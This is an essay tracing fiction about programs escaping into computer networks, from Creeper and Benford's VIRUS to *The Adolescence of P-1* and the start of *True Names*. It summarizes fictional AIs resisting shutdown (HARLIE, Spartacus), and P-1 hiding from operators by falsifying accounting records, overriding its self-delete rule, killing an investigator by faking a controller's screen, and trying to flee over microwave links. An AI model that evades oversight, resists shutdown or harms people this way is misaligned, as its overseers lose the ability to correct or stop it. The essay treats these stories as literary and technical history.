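# AI escape into computer networks in fiction, from The Adolescence of P-1 to Transcendence

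## Linked computers and self-copying programs before 1977

Network escape is a recurring science fiction plot in which a computer program, or a human mind turned into one, escapes the machine that holds it by moving or copying itself to other computers over a network. Switching off the original machine then no longer gets rid of it. The plot took its full form in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about a student's program that spreads through American business and university computers. Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) set it in a network that people enter as if it were a place. In the film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a man's mind leaves his body for the telephone network. In *Transcendence* (2014), a dying scientist's mind escapes from a computer that someone connects to the internet.

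The stories differ a good deal in how the escape works. They can be compared by what first held the program (a missing cable, a password or an order from its owner), which link it left by, what it ran on afterwards, and what it would take to remove it. A program always runs on some physical machine that somebody owns and pays for. Removal gets harder with every machine that holds a copy, and harder still if nobody has a list of those machines.

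The answers depend on what a network was when each story was written. Networks in the 1970s were much smaller and slower than they are now.

### Mainframes, telephone lines and the ARPANET

In the mid-1970s, a business or university typically did most of its computing on one or a few mainframes, room-sized machines that each served many users. Prices ran from hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions. Jerry Burchfiel, an engineer at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), worked on an operating system called TENEX. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jerry Burchfiel* (2017), he considered TENEX economical because it could run on a half-million-dollar machine when some rivals needed one costing $5 million.

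People shared these machines in two ways. They could hand in a job on punched cards and come back for the printout, or they could use time-sharing, in which the computer switched so quickly among many users at terminals that each seemed to have it to themselves. Either way, machine time cost money, and the operating system recorded how many seconds each person used. These records matter in several of the stories, because a program that spreads has to use machine time that someone is charged for.

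A terminal was a keyboard with a printer or a screen. A terminal in another building or city connected to the computer by telephone through a modem, which turned bits into tones and back. An ordinary dial-up connection carried 110 or 300 bits (10 or 30 characters) per second. Companies that leased a private line could commonly get 2,400 to 9,600 bits per second.

Most of these links were useless as escape routes because a typical terminal could only type or display text, not run a program. A program needed a line to another computer that would accept a job from an unknown sender and was of a type that could execute it. Some mainframes did pass jobs to one another over leased circuits, and telephone companies rented out automatic calling units that let a computer dial a number by itself. But callers normally had to give an account name and password, and a program written for one manufacturer's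 machine would not run on another's.

The main exception was the ARPANET, which linked computers to each other. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began this research network in 1969, and the internet grew from it. At each site, a small dedicated machine split messages into packets and forwarded them over leased lines at 50,000 bits per second. A program 100,000 characters long would take about 55 minutes to send over a 300-bit-per-second telephone connection and 16 seconds over an ARPANET line running at full rate.

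The ARPANET was fast but tiny. *The First Email Message*, a history of early network mail, puts it at 15 nodes in 1971, among them the University of California at Los Angeles, the University of Utah and BBN in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One node could serve several computers, so counts of computers are higher: 23 in April 1971, 62 in June 1974 and 111 in March 1977. Nearly all belonged to universities, laboratories, defense contractors and the military, and banks' mainframes were not connected.

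The network was also poorly secured. In his December 1973 memo, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Bob Metcalfe complained that sites used to protecting a computer by locking the room had not yet learned to protect it from remote users. People chose their first names or initials as passwords. Some ARPANET access points accepted calls from any terminal with a modem without identifying the caller, and Metcalfe wrote that their telephone numbers circulated like numbers on the walls of phone booths. A writer in the mid-1970s could therefore set a story on the telephone system, which reached everywhere but mostly led to humans and password prompts, or on a research network that led straight to other computers, but only about a hundred of them.

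### Moving, copying and Creeper

*Worms, Viruses, etc*, a set of Harvard University slides by Scott Bradner (1989), gives the usual definitions of the two kinds of self-spreading program. A worm copies itself from one computer system to another and modifies no programs there. A virus installs copies of itself inside other programs, so it moves with them and runs when they do. Fiction writers often call both kinds viruses. A computer running either kind is a host.

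A more important distinction for escape stories is whether the program moves or copies itself. A program that moves exists in one place at a time, so finding and deleting it gets rid of it for good. A program that copies itself leaves the original running, and it can spread again if even one copy survives. The two kinds are closely related, because a computer sends a program to another machine by writing a duplicate there. Moving a program therefore means copying it and then erasing the original, and a moving program becomes a copying one if the erasure fails.

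Programs could copy themselves without a network. Paul Winalski, who had worked at the computer maker DEC, remembered jobs on IBM mainframes of the 1960s that resubmitted themselves as new jobs until they filled the queue and crashed the system. SPC (2019) quotes his recollection in *Happy birthday Morris worm*, a mailing-list post. Those jobs did not move to other computers. The first program known to have traveled between computers on the ARPANET was Creeper, and two people wrote two versions of it.

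Bob Thomas of BBN wrote the original Creeper in 1971. His colleague Ray Tomlinson, better known as the inventor of network email, explained its purpose decades later in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*. Thomas was working on RSEXEC, a system meant to let an application move between computers while it was running. The application might move from a busy machine on the East Coast to one on the West Coast, where it was still early morning, or to the computer that held its data, so that the data didn't all have to be sent to it. RSEXEC packed up the running program with its data and sent it to another copy of RSEXEC, which unpacked and resumed it. Thomas wrote Creeper to demonstrate this. It printed "I'm the Creeper, catch me if you can" and moved to the next machine without leaving a copy behind, so there was only ever one.

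Tomlinson then altered Creeper so that it sometimes replicated instead of jumping. He did not remember exactly why, but thought he had in mind an analysis program that would find signs of more data at another site and start a second copy of itself to handle it. He also saw that a replicating program with a bug might fail to detect that it had already visited a site and go on copying itself forever. So he wrote Reaper, which traveled the same way and terminated any Creeper it found. The only difficulty was determining when Reaper had finished, so Tomlinson had it keep a list of the machines it had visited, which was easy with so few of them. A Creeper could still, in principle, hop back to a machine that Reaper had just cleared, and this problem gets worse with more machines.

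Creeper could run only inside RSEXEC, which BBN needed permission from each site's operators to install. The two men ran Creeper a few times, mostly on BBN's own machines for debugging, then a couple of times to check that it worked more widely and a couple of times for the demonstration. Popular histories describe this as an outbreak. Scientific American's *Electronic Pathogens*, for example, describes Creeper as infecting the ARPANET. Tomlinson objected to the word "infected" and said Creeper was "more like an allergy test than a common cold." He remembered no unintended problems on any machine.

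He put the maximum at 28 computers, the number of ARPANET sites that he believed were running TENEX. That figure is probably too high for 1971 and may belong to a later year. The whole network had about 15 nodes in 1971, not every machine on it ran TENEX, and he was recalling the number more than forty years later. Creeper moved only to computers where people had prepared a place for it, and it did not break passwords or evade operators.

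### "The Scarred Man" and the telephone as a route

The fictional version, which travelled by telephone, came slightly earlier. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, wrote "The Scarred Man" in 1969 and published it in the magazine *Venture* in May 1970. The full text, with a 1999 afterword, is in Benford's *The Scarred Man Returns*. In the story, the ambitious Sapiro and his brother-in-law Garner, a mathematician, both work for a huge computer company. Over dinner, they work out how to make money from its machines.

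Their program makes a computer dial seven-digit telephone numbers at random. If a human answers, it hangs up. If a computer of the same type answers, which the program identifies by a special signal, it transmits itself along with an instruction to run the job and charge it to whatever account is in use. The second computer then starts dialing too. Each machine does this for five or ten seconds at a time, at random intervals, interrupting other people's calculations. Users notice only that standard jobs take a little longer than usual, and because the delays follow no pattern, everyone blames the hardware.

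Benford considered who would pay for the program's computing time. The story's narrator compares the scheme to his childhood idea of an army of windup toys, each winding up the next. The toys would all run down, because none can pass on as much energy as it received. Sapiro's program keeps running because each new host supplies more computing time, charged to its own customers' accounts.

In the story, each machine dials a random number about every twenty minutes, or 72 times a day, and Garner calculates that half of the company's computers in North America will have the program within five months. There are about ten million seven-digit numbers. If 8,400 of them belonged to suitable computers, the first machine would need 16 or 17 days on average to find a second. The number of hosts would then double roughly every eleven or twelve days and reach half of the total after about 150 days, which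 matches Garner's estimate. With only 1,000 suitable computers, the first successful call alone would take about four and a half months. Random dialing therefore works if computers with telephones are common, as they might be in the story's 1990s. In 1970 the United States had only tens of thousands of computers, and most had no need for a telephone connection. Benford also seems to have missed that a seven-digit number normally reaches only the caller's own area code, so the program as he described it would have had trouble spreading beyond that area.

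Sapiro calls the program VIRUS, though in Bradner's terms it is a worm. He and Garner leave the company and become consultants selling a cure, VACCINE, which countermands it. Cleaning one machine is quick, though Sapiro brings assistants to fiddle with the equipment for hours so that it looks difficult. Sooner or later an untreated computer calls and reinstalls VIRUS, so the consultants never run out of customers. To get rid of it for good, someone would have to clean every infected computer before any of them could call a clean one. Most escape stories after Benford's depend on this difficulty.

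Benford says he had tried the idea himself. As a postdoctoral researcher at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, he wrote a few lines of Fortran that told the computer to attach them to programs on their way to a certain terminal. Within hours the lines turned up in other programs. By the next day they were in a good deal of unrelated code, and he sent a message telling people which lines to remove. This was a virus in the strict sense because it was carried inside other programs, unlike the VIRUS in his story. He adds that he did the same in messages to the laboratory at Los Alamos, and connects this with the ARPANET in 1969. His memory must be off in some detail, because the ARPANET had only four sites at the end of that year, and neither laboratory was among them.

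### *When HARLIE Was One*

Benford's program has no intelligence, and Sapiro and Garner plan everything it does. David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) has both a self-spreading program and a thinking machine. HARLIE is a computer that a company built to be self-aware and program itself. According to Novotny's *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), the directors consider the project a waste of money and want to switch HARLIE off and sell the parts. David Auberson, the psychologist in charge, then discovers that HARLIE has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them.

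Gerrold stops short of having HARLIE escape. HARLIE reaches other computers through the telephone lines but uses them only as tools, and it stays in its own hardware, where only a vote of the board would remove it. It saves itself by producing 180,000 feet of printed specifications for an even greater machine, the G.O.D. (Graphic Omniscient Device), and by cultivating a scientist who turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies the board into accepting the plan.

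One character brings up the self-spreading program by asking another whether he remembers the VIRUS program. It works much like Benford's. A computer with an automatic dialer calls numbers at random until it reaches another such computer, and VIRUS installs itself there. In the version that 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) reprints, VIRUS then erases itself from the first machine, so it moves between computers as Thomas's Creeper did, rather than multiplying like Benford's program.

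Gerrold published the novel in 1972 and a revised version, subtitled *Release 2.0*, in 1988, and people quote the two texts as if they were one. The extracts in 3OHA probably come from the later text. They appear beside a preface from a 2014 edition, and the post expands HARLIE's name as "Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine", while Novotny, describing the 1972 novel, gives "Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents". Two of the extracts look like additions, so they aren't safe evidence of what Gerrold imagined in 1972. One describes targeted programs called WORMS, a word that in this sense came from John Brunner's novel three years after Gerrold's. The other lists levels of defense against SPORES, PHAGES and PARASITES.

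There is stronger evidence that the random dialing was in the original version. The security researcher Steven Bellovin (1992), in *Re: Viruses DO belong here!*, said that his quotations came from the original and not from *Release 2.0*. Bradner's slides print the dialing passage under a 1972 copyright date. They have an ellipsis exactly where the clause about erasing would be, so Bradner probably cut that clause from the 1972 text.

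The virus section may not have appeared in the first printing of Gerrold's novel. Tim May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled interviews in which Gerrold said that the section had been left out of that printing, and that he and his publishers put it back in later ones after Brunner's book made the subject popular. May warned that his memory might be faulty, but the quotations from Bellovin and Bradner don't disprove his account, because a later printing would carry the same 1972 copyright date. Settling the question would require a copy of the novel printed before 1975. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, reported that the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates the computing sense of "virus" to Gerrold's novel and 1972. Mullins thought Benford's story deserved at least a bracketed mention and cited pages 128 and 129 of the 1970 magazine,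 where Sapiro names his program.

The idea may be older than either. In the 2014 preface, Gerrold says that a programmer told him about VIRUS and VACCINE as a joke in the late summer of 1968, a year before Benford wrote his story. In the novel, a character says that a science fiction writer once used the idea but that it had been around long before that.

3OHA also reprints an exchange about prevention, though it is unclear which edition the exchange comes from. One speaker proposes leaving out the telephone link to the data banks, which would create what engineers now call an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. The other speaker refuses because the data banks need the link in both directions to be of any use. VACCINE would not solve the problem either, since for every VACCINE somebody could write a VIRUS immune to it. This conflict between security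 and efficiency runs through the whole genre, and the computers' owners nearly always choose the connection.

### *The Shockwave Rider*

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) replaces random telephone calls with a single continental data network, which holds everyone's credit, identity and records in early twenty-first-century America. Nick Haflinger, a fugitive from a government school for gifted children, can program it from any touch-tone telephone. In a comment at File 770, a science fiction news site, Benford said that Brunner had heard the idea of self-spreading code from him during a visit in 1969, though if so, Brunner changed it considerably.

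He called his programs tapeworms, after the parasite, which has a head and a long train of segments that can each produce more worms. A data-net tapeworm likewise has a head followed by blocks of code that each act on databases and other systems. Researchers who built such programs in a laboratory later adopted the name, shortened to "worm".

The book contains several worms, which become harder to remove as the story goes on. An enemy of Haflinger's releases one that moves from one point in the network to another each time someone types Haflinger's credit code into a keyboard. Removing a worm like that takes days, sometimes weeks. Another protects Hearing Aid, a telephone service to which people confess in private, by scrambling network traffic if the authorities attack the service. Haflinger realizes that the government could destroy this worm if it prepared for the disruption first, so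 he writes a replacement that nobody can remove without dismantling the network.

His last worm opens the government's secret files to everyone. There is no complete copy to hunt down, because its parts are stored all over the network. If someone disables one segment, the worm divides and sends a duplicate head to fetch a spare from another station. Sapiro's customers could clean their own machine and use it until another call reinfected it. Haflinger's worm has a new and strong defense against removal, because his opponents would have to shut down the system that carries their money and orders, and the shutdown would hurt them more than the worm does.

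The tapeworms are still tools. Haflinger writes them, chooses their targets and has political reasons for releasing them. Brunner goes a little further only once, when Haflinger admits that he no longer knows exactly what is in his masterpiece, because it automatically picks up new pieces as it works its way into places he never guessed existed. Even this tapeworm has no wishes of its own, and Brunner never suggests that it might acquire any.

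By 1975 the elements of the escaped-AI story had all appeared in print, but in different books. HARLIE thinks and fears being switched off, but engineers designed it as a mind from the start, and it lives only in the machine they built. VIRUS spreads widely to enrich Sapiro, and the tapeworms do so to further Haflinger's revolution, but neither becomes more aware by reaching more computers. No one had yet written about a program that spreads for its own purposes and becomes a mind by spreading.

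## The Adolescence of P-1 (1977): a program that lives across mainframes

Macmillan published Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* in November 1977. In it, a student writes a program that breaks into mainframes and copies itself from one to the next, and he loses control of it within two days. Over the next two years or so, P-1 (short for "Privileged One") spreads to about 20,000 computers, becomes conscious, learns English and tracks him down to ask for help.

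Ryan seems to have published no other novel. Donald Byrd (1981), in the BYTE magazine article *Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers*, writes that Ryan was born in 1942 and worked as a computer troubleshooter. Ryan knew IBM mainframes well, and the book describes in detail how P-1 breaks in, how much memory it has and who pays its telephone bills.

### Teaching a program to break in

In 1974 Gregory Burgess, an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, becomes obsessed with taking over the university's IBM System/360. A 360 ran many people's programs under a master program, the supervisor, which allocated memory and processor time and kept the programs from interfering with one another. The hardware used a short record, the program status word, to distinguish the supervisor from ordinary programs. On a real 360, a zero in one position of this word let a program use instructions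 reserved for the supervisor, and zeros in another part gave it access to all of the memory. Gregory therefore tries to set his program's status word to zero. He nearly succeeds several times, and the university expels him.

A friend then tells him about an article on teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe. *Odd book* (Cisin, 2020), a mailing-list post, identifies this as a real article, Martin Gardner's column in the March 1962 issue of *Scientific American*. The column describes a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie had made from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position in the game and held beads in several colors, one for each possible move. To choose the machine's move, Michie shook the box for the current position and drew a bead. If the machine lost, he removed the beads he had drawn during the game, and if it won, he put them back with a few more of the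 same colors. Losing moves became rarer, and the machine learned to play well although nobody had given it any tactics.

This method suits break-ins because an attempt to take over a supervisor also ends in a clear success or failure. Gregory replaces the beads with pieces of program. He fills almost four reels of magnetic tape with alternative subroutines, and his program uses them to replace any subroutine that proves useless. Byrd estimates that four reels would hold about 800,000 lines. Gregory rents another 360 by the hour from a service bureau, a company that sold computing time, and this time he takes over the supervisor.

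Summaries of the novel disagree about what happens at Waterloo. According to Byrd, who quotes the book at length, the university expels Gregory before he hears of the matchboxes. In the security company Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018), he loses his place because a learning program he tries on the university's computer disrupts the daily work. Byrd also identifies the computer as a 360/75, while Cisin identifies it as a 360/30. SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) quotes a passage from early in the novel in which one computer has just under three megabytes of memory. If that computer is Waterloo's, Byrd has the right model, since a 360/30 had at most 64 kilobytes.

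### The System

The service bureau's computer is connected to other mainframes. Once Gregory's program passes for the supervisor, it can submit itself to them as a job and take them over too. Every computer in the book is an IBM 360, so Ryan avoids the problem of incompatible machines. IBM had marketed the 360 family with the promise that programs written for one model would run on others.

Gregory now writes a second learning program, which he calls The System. It has four parts:

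- a routine that takes over the supervisor
- an analyzer that examines a block of machine instructions and works out what it does
- an acquisition routine that apparently runs in the supervisor's place
- a generator that does the analyzer's job in reverse, writing the machine instructions for any function it needs

Ryan says the generator supplies creativity. It also makes The System much harder to predict than Gregory's first program, which could only choose among subroutines he had prepared.

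The System's main goal is to acquire storage, taking as much as it can from each host without disturbing the host's work. Its second goal is to avoid detection, and if necessary it is supposed to delete itself so that the host can carry on. It follows any communication link it finds, tries to break into the computer at the other end, and records failed attempts so that it can do better next time. When it gets in, it reserves some memory and installs a copy of itself with everything it has learned. The original keeps running, and from then on each copy learns separately, so the copy in Chicago can benefit from a later failure in Toronto only if the two keep exchanging messages.

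To stay hidden, the program falsifies reports of how much machine time people have used. According to Palo Alto Networks, it also disables the computers' blinking lights, which might have shown operators that a machine was busier than its records suggested. Later it gets into banks' computers and hides the cost of its communications. In Benford's story, by contrast, the customers of the infected machines unknowingly paid for VIRUS.

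In *Fiction->History*, another mailing-list post, Sheldon (2015) remembered reading the novel when he worked with mainframes. He found the networking reasonable but could not believe that so many administrators would approve bills mindlessly and never cross-check anything. His doubt was reasonable. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, caught an intruder after two sets of accounting records differed by 75 cents. P-1 would have had to change every record of a transaction consistently, including any on paper.

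At 3:45 on September 14, 1974, Gregory starts transmitting The System into a large Chicago network, expecting it to die out. When he asks for its status, it reports 114 systems and 266,098 kilobytes of memory. Byrd says this spread took two days, while Kirkus Reviews (1977) says one. If it took two days, the number of hosts doubled about every seven hours. At 1,200 bits per second, a computer could send a program of up to 3.8 megabytes in seven hours. The spread in Ryan's opening is therefore possible over the telephone lines of the day, as long as the copies rarely fail to break in.

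The growth then slows sharply. At the original rate, the program would have reached 20,000 systems on the fifth day, but it takes more than two years, doubling about every three and a half months. Either a shortage of linked computers or the need to avoid attention would explain this. Ryan imagines that nearly all of North America's business mainframes are connected, which was far from true. The network can't be the ARPANET, which was far too small, although Palo Alto Networks supposes it is.

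### The order to stop

Alarmed by the program's success, Gregory loads a destruct routine. It fails, but The System stops answering his status command, and he eventually treats the project as finished. He cannot tell from the lack of response whether the program is gone or hiding. Tomlinson's Reaper kept its own list of the machines it had visited, but Gregory's only list of hosts is the one the program keeps, and he has lost access to it.

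The failure seems odd at first because Gregory had told The System to delete itself when a host's operation required it. Byrd, comparing the novel with another, writes that P-1 overrides its original program within 48 hours. A rule like this is fragile in any program that copies and changes itself. Copies that obey the rule disappear, while any copy in which a change has disabled it survives and spreads. After enough copying, most of the survivors will lack the rule, even if it was never removed deliberately.

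### Hunger, fear and memory

In Ryan's account, the program's two goals, finding storage and avoiding detection, work like hunger and fear in an animal. They give it reasons to learn, and it becomes a mind once it has enough memory. P-1 itself later gives Gregory this explanation.

In 1975 and 1976 the program keeps growing, and by the time it controls 7,700 systems it has started a history file. The file records its past decisions so that it can analyze them and make better ones. It starts small and ends up occupying two dozen systems and 115 megabytes. P-1 learns that it depends on electric power and that humans can switch it off. While improving its own code it finds Gregory's name in the remarks, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, and begins to wonder who he is. (Machine code contains no such notes, so P-1 must have had Gregory's original text as well.)

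The part of the theory about fear is more convincing than the part about storage. To stay hidden, a program needs to predict what operators will notice. That requires information about the operators and about its own effects on the machine, so a program that gets better at hiding will end up with a description of itself. Ryan gives no comparable reason why more storage should produce awareness. Benford's VIRUS also takes computer time and escapes notice, but it could fill every machine in the country without changing, because it learns nothing. The history file probably matters more than the number of megabytes, but it doesn't explain why P-1 has feelings, which readers just have to accept.

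In late 1976 or a little later, Gregory is working as a programmer at American File Drawer, a computing firm in the United States. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* describes how the company's mainframe suspends its work and types CALL GREGORY. His colleagues fetch him, and he has a typed conversation with P-1, which now writes fluent English. P-1 switches the computer off and on again to impress him, and says that an engineering change installed on November 2, 1976 made this possible. Presumably P-1 ordered the change and somebody carried it out in good faith.

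### 20,195 systems and 5,805 megabytes

P-1 tells Gregory that it now controls 20,195 systems with 5,805 megabytes of memory, or about 0.29 megabytes each. The first 114 averaged 2.3 megabytes, so most of the later ones must be much smaller. Many real 360s had no more than a quarter of a megabyte. The figure of 5,805 megabytes therefore looks like the machines' total memory, only part of which P-1 could use. In one instance that SF Potpourri quotes, P-1 takes 18 of 48 megabytes.

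Line speed would have limited P-1 more than memory did. The table shows how long it would take to send one machine's 0.29 megabytes, the whole 5,800 megabytes and a planned 4-gigabyte memory over a single line. The lowest speed is that of an ordinary dial-up connection, the highest is that of an ARPANET line, and the middle one, 1,200 bits per second, is an assumed value.

| Line speed (bits per second) | One machine's share | 4 gigabytes | The whole of P-1 |
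|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 1,200 | 32 minutes | 309 days | 447 days |
| 50,000 | 46 seconds | 7.4 days | 10.7 days |

Using many lines at once would shorten these times. Each of the 20,000 machines could pass its contents to a neighbor in about half an hour. But moving all of P-1 into one building would be limited by that building's lines, and even a hundred of them, at 1,200 bits per second each, would need four and a half days.

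P-1 would find it harder to think across several mainframes than to move between them. A large 360 could read eight characters from its own memory in about a microsecond. Sending them over a 1,200-bit line takes 53 milliseconds, roughly 50,000 times as long, even when the connection is already open. A chain of thought that took one second inside a single machine would take about 14 hours if every step had to wait for data from another. Ryan doesn't slow P-1's conversation to match, but Vernor Vinge made slow thought part of his plot four years later.

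So P-1 could not treat 20,000 computers as one big memory. Each host would have to work mostly with the data it already held and send the others only short results. Fetching the 115-megabyte history file over one line would take nine days, but if each of the two dozen machines searched its own part and sent back a sentence, P-1 could have an answer soon after the slowest finished. A mind built this way would resemble a company with 20,000 small offices more than a brain. The hosts would often have outdated information about one another, and it is unclear which one would be writing when P-1 typed "I".

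### One home: Crysto and Pi-Delta

P-1 has good reasons to want a single machine of its own. It has to keep doing the daily work of all its hosts so that their owners don't notice it, and Palo Alto Networks describes it as annoyed at having to do this while trying to learn. It could also lose part of itself at any time to a power failure or a suspicious operator. P-1 has become interested in Dr. Wilfred Hundley's research on cryogenic memory, which works at very low temperatures. The new memory, Crysto, is faster than the magnetic core memory of a 360, and P-1 expects to fit entirely inside it. P-1 needs a human to recruit Hundley and chooses Gregory. Gregory and Linda, now his wife, use money from P-1 to start a company to build a 4-gigabyte unit.

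An ordinary 360 could address only 16 megabytes, so Crysto would hold about 250 times as much. That is still less than the 5.8 gigabytes P-1 already controls. This need not be a mistake by Ryan, because the owners' programs use some of the hosts' memory, and a single machine needs only one copy of the code that 20,000 hosts each have to store.

P-1 also wants a safe building. It suspects that the government runs a large secret computer center in West Virginia, and it controls two machines that seem to be linked to the center. The center, Pi-Delta, can run for a long time without outside supplies. It simulates global battles and breaks codes on three linked 360/105s, a model that IBM never made. P-1 tries to enter through the two linked machines, but Pi-Delta's security is much better than a bank's. The staff quickly discover the attempt, and military investigators start looking for whoever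 is behind it.

Moving into such a place would make P-1 faster and protect it from power cuts and careless operators, but it would also let its enemies destroy it by blowing up one building. While P-1 is spread out, it is as hard to remove as Benford's VIRUS, because they would in practice have to shut down most of the country's business computers at once. Brunner's Haflinger left no complete copy of his last worm anywhere for the government to attack. That arrangement suits a worm with a single task better than it suits P-1, which also wants to think.

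The government eventually lets P-1 into Pi-Delta. Burke, a Navy investigator, works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi-Delta and persuade P-1 to serve as the center's security monitor. P-1 compiles personality profiles of everyone it deals with and concludes from Burke's that he is dangerous. While Burke is on a plane, P-1 alters the display on a flight controller's screen. The controller gives the wrong instructions, and the plane crashes. P-1 can commit this murder without a body because the pilot trusts the controller, who trusts the screen.

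The military decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks. P-1 tries to leave over Pi-Delta's microwave links, but its opponents notice and destroy the antennas. They have more time than the scene suggests, because 4 gigabytes would take almost six hours to send at 1.5 million bits per second, the speed of a digital telephone trunk of the period. P-1 has also placed explosives around the building, but Gregory's side persuades it to let the soldiers in and spare their lives. The soldiers start preparing the computer room for demolition and kill Gregory when he tries to stop them. P-1 then sets off its remaining explosives and destroys the site.

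Some months later Linda visits the computer room at Waterloo and types "p 1" at a terminal. As she turns to go, the terminal prints OOLCAY ITAY, which is "cool it" in Pig Latin.

The ending fits the numbers better than the failed escape does. All of P-1 could not have left over a microwave link in a few minutes, but a copy of the original program could have. A 3.8-megabyte program takes about ten minutes to send at 50,000 bits per second and 20 seconds on the faster trunk. The copy may not even have needed to travel, since P-1 had no reason to erase itself from its old hosts when it moved into Pi-Delta. It is less clear whether the Waterloo program is the same P-1, because a three-megabyte computer could hold only about a two-thousandth of the memory P-1 once controlled. The program remembers how to joke with Linda, but Ryan doesn't say what else it has kept or how many other computers have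 a copy.

### Reviews and the 1984 film

Critics liked P-1 more than the technical passages. Kirkus Reviews found the details almost impossible to follow at times but didn't mind, because P-1 was "outrageously fetching" and Ryan a born storyteller. *The New York Times* praised the idea of the computer as a child with awesome powers and the emotions of a baby, and called the book part science fiction and part crime novel. PaperBackSwap's *The Adolescence of P-1* reprints these Times extracts from the publisher's advertising, which selected favorable ones.

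The Canadian broadcaster CBC adapted the novel for television in 1984 as *Hide and Seek*. An online listing, *Hide and Seek* (2024), names René Bonnière as director. The 56-minute film moves Gregory to a Toronto high school and gives him home computers, which was plausible by then. The issue of BYTE with Byrd's article also carried an advertisement for a $279 modem that could dial numbers by itself, so a teenager could own the equipment that Benford's computer company had needed for VIRUS. The modem ran at only 300 bits per second, which was too slow to transmit a mind but fast enough to log in to someone else's mainframe.

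In the film, that mainframe belongs to a nuclear power plant. B&S About Movies' *Hide and Seek (1984)* (2021) says that P-1 means to use the plant as a weapon to subjugate humanity, while TMDB's *Hide and Seek (1984)* describes the connection as an accident. Viewers have called the film a copy of *WarGames* (1983), in which another teenager with a modem reaches a military computer. B&S About Movies notes that Ryan's novel came before either film, but suggests that the success of *WarGames* prompted the CBC to make its version. The change of target makes the film easier to follow than the book, because the danger of a reactor is more obvious than a program's reason for wanting 4 gigabytes of cold memory.

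### Could P-1 have learned English?

Byrd's article contains the most serious criticism of the novel. He could not believe that P-1 had taught itself English and a great deal about the world. He thought it had enough hardware, which he estimated at roughly 250 times the memory and speed of the CYBER 205, the largest computer then in existence.

P-1 gets its knowledge from publishers and newspapers, which had begun to set type by computer. It reads Shakespeare, Conan Doyle and Faulkner, and three newspapers a day. Byrd replied that a program could look up each word in a dictionary without understanding it any better, as the designers of early translation programs had discovered. He thought that P-1 could not have reached the level of a third grader even with a teacher, and that more computing power would not have helped. His example was a chess program that plays perfectly by examining every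 possible game. There are at least 10¹²⁰ such games, so a computer 250 times as fast would make no real difference.

Byrd preferred James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), in which experts test whether an intelligent computer network would resist being switched off. They build a system called Spartacus on a space station, give it a survival instinct and attack it with gradually harder problems. It learns a great deal about defending itself but, as far as Byrd could tell, no English. Hogan's experts keep the experiment away from everyone else's computers, a precaution that nobody in Ryan's novel considers. Even so, Spartacus arranges for the people on the station to die with it if they cut off its power.

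Byrd's chess argument rules out perfect play by exhaustive search, but a program can play well without it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching very fast and judging positions a limited number of moves ahead. Byrd also suggested that Ryan could have made the book more plausible by setting it in the 1990s, with faster IBM machines and a genius as the programmer, but faster machines should have made little difference if brute force is useless.

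Byrd was wrong to think that a program could get nothing out of reading on its own, though his point was stronger in 1981 than it is now. The matchboxes learn because each game ends in a win or a loss, and The System learns to break in because each attempt works or fails. A page of Faulkner gives a reader no score, and Ryan never supplies one. Today's language models get one by predicting the next word in a text and checking the guess against the actual word. They have learned fluent English and much about the world this way, mostly from text that no teacher had marked. Some that can hold a simple conversation fit in less than 5.8 gigabytes.

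He was probably still right about P-1. The CYBER 205 could do at most about 400 million calculations per second, so P-1, at Byrd's generous estimate of 250 times that speed, could do 100 billion. Running without a break from September 1974 to the end of 1976, it would have done about 7 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Training even a small conversational model typically takes more than 10²¹, at least a hundred times as many. P-1 would also have had to train in its hosts' spare time, with 20,000 machines exchanging what they had learned at 150 characters per second.

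## True Names (1981): a security program left running

P-1 replies quickly even though slow telephone lines connect the parts of its mind. In *True Names* (1981), Vernor Vinge made the slowness of such a mind the main clue in a mystery. Government agents and hackers hunt for someone called the Mailman, who is quietly taking over the computers that run the United States and takes at least an hour to answer any message.

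Vinge taught at San Diego State University, first mathematics and later mostly computer science. He told The New York Times that teaching networks and operating systems constantly gave him ideas for stories. He wrote *True Names* between June 1979 and January 1980, and the idea came from an online conversation with a stranger. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's interview with him for *Wired*, he recalled that the university had bought a small computer with a few dial-in lines in 1978 or 1979, and that he worked on it from home through a 300-bit-per-second modem. One day another user began typing to him through TALK, a program for exchanging messages with someone on the same machine. Each tried to find out who the other was. Vinge finally said he had to go because he was really a personality simulator, a program that imitates a person. In the longer version quoted in Janet Abbate's *True Risks?*,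 he added that his artificial nature would become obvious if he kept talking.

In the novella, the Mailman is a program that passes for human because it never has to keep up a live conversation.

### The Other Plane

The story takes place around 2020 or later, since the ARPANET is by then more than half a century old. Ninety-eight percent of jobs involve a computer terminal. Optical cables and satellites link the world's computers, and anyone can rent processor time on a distant machine, even one in orbit. When the novella came out, the internet had only a couple of hundred host machines, according to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*. Vinge told Salon (1999) that a friend who read the novella at the time found it too far-fetched.

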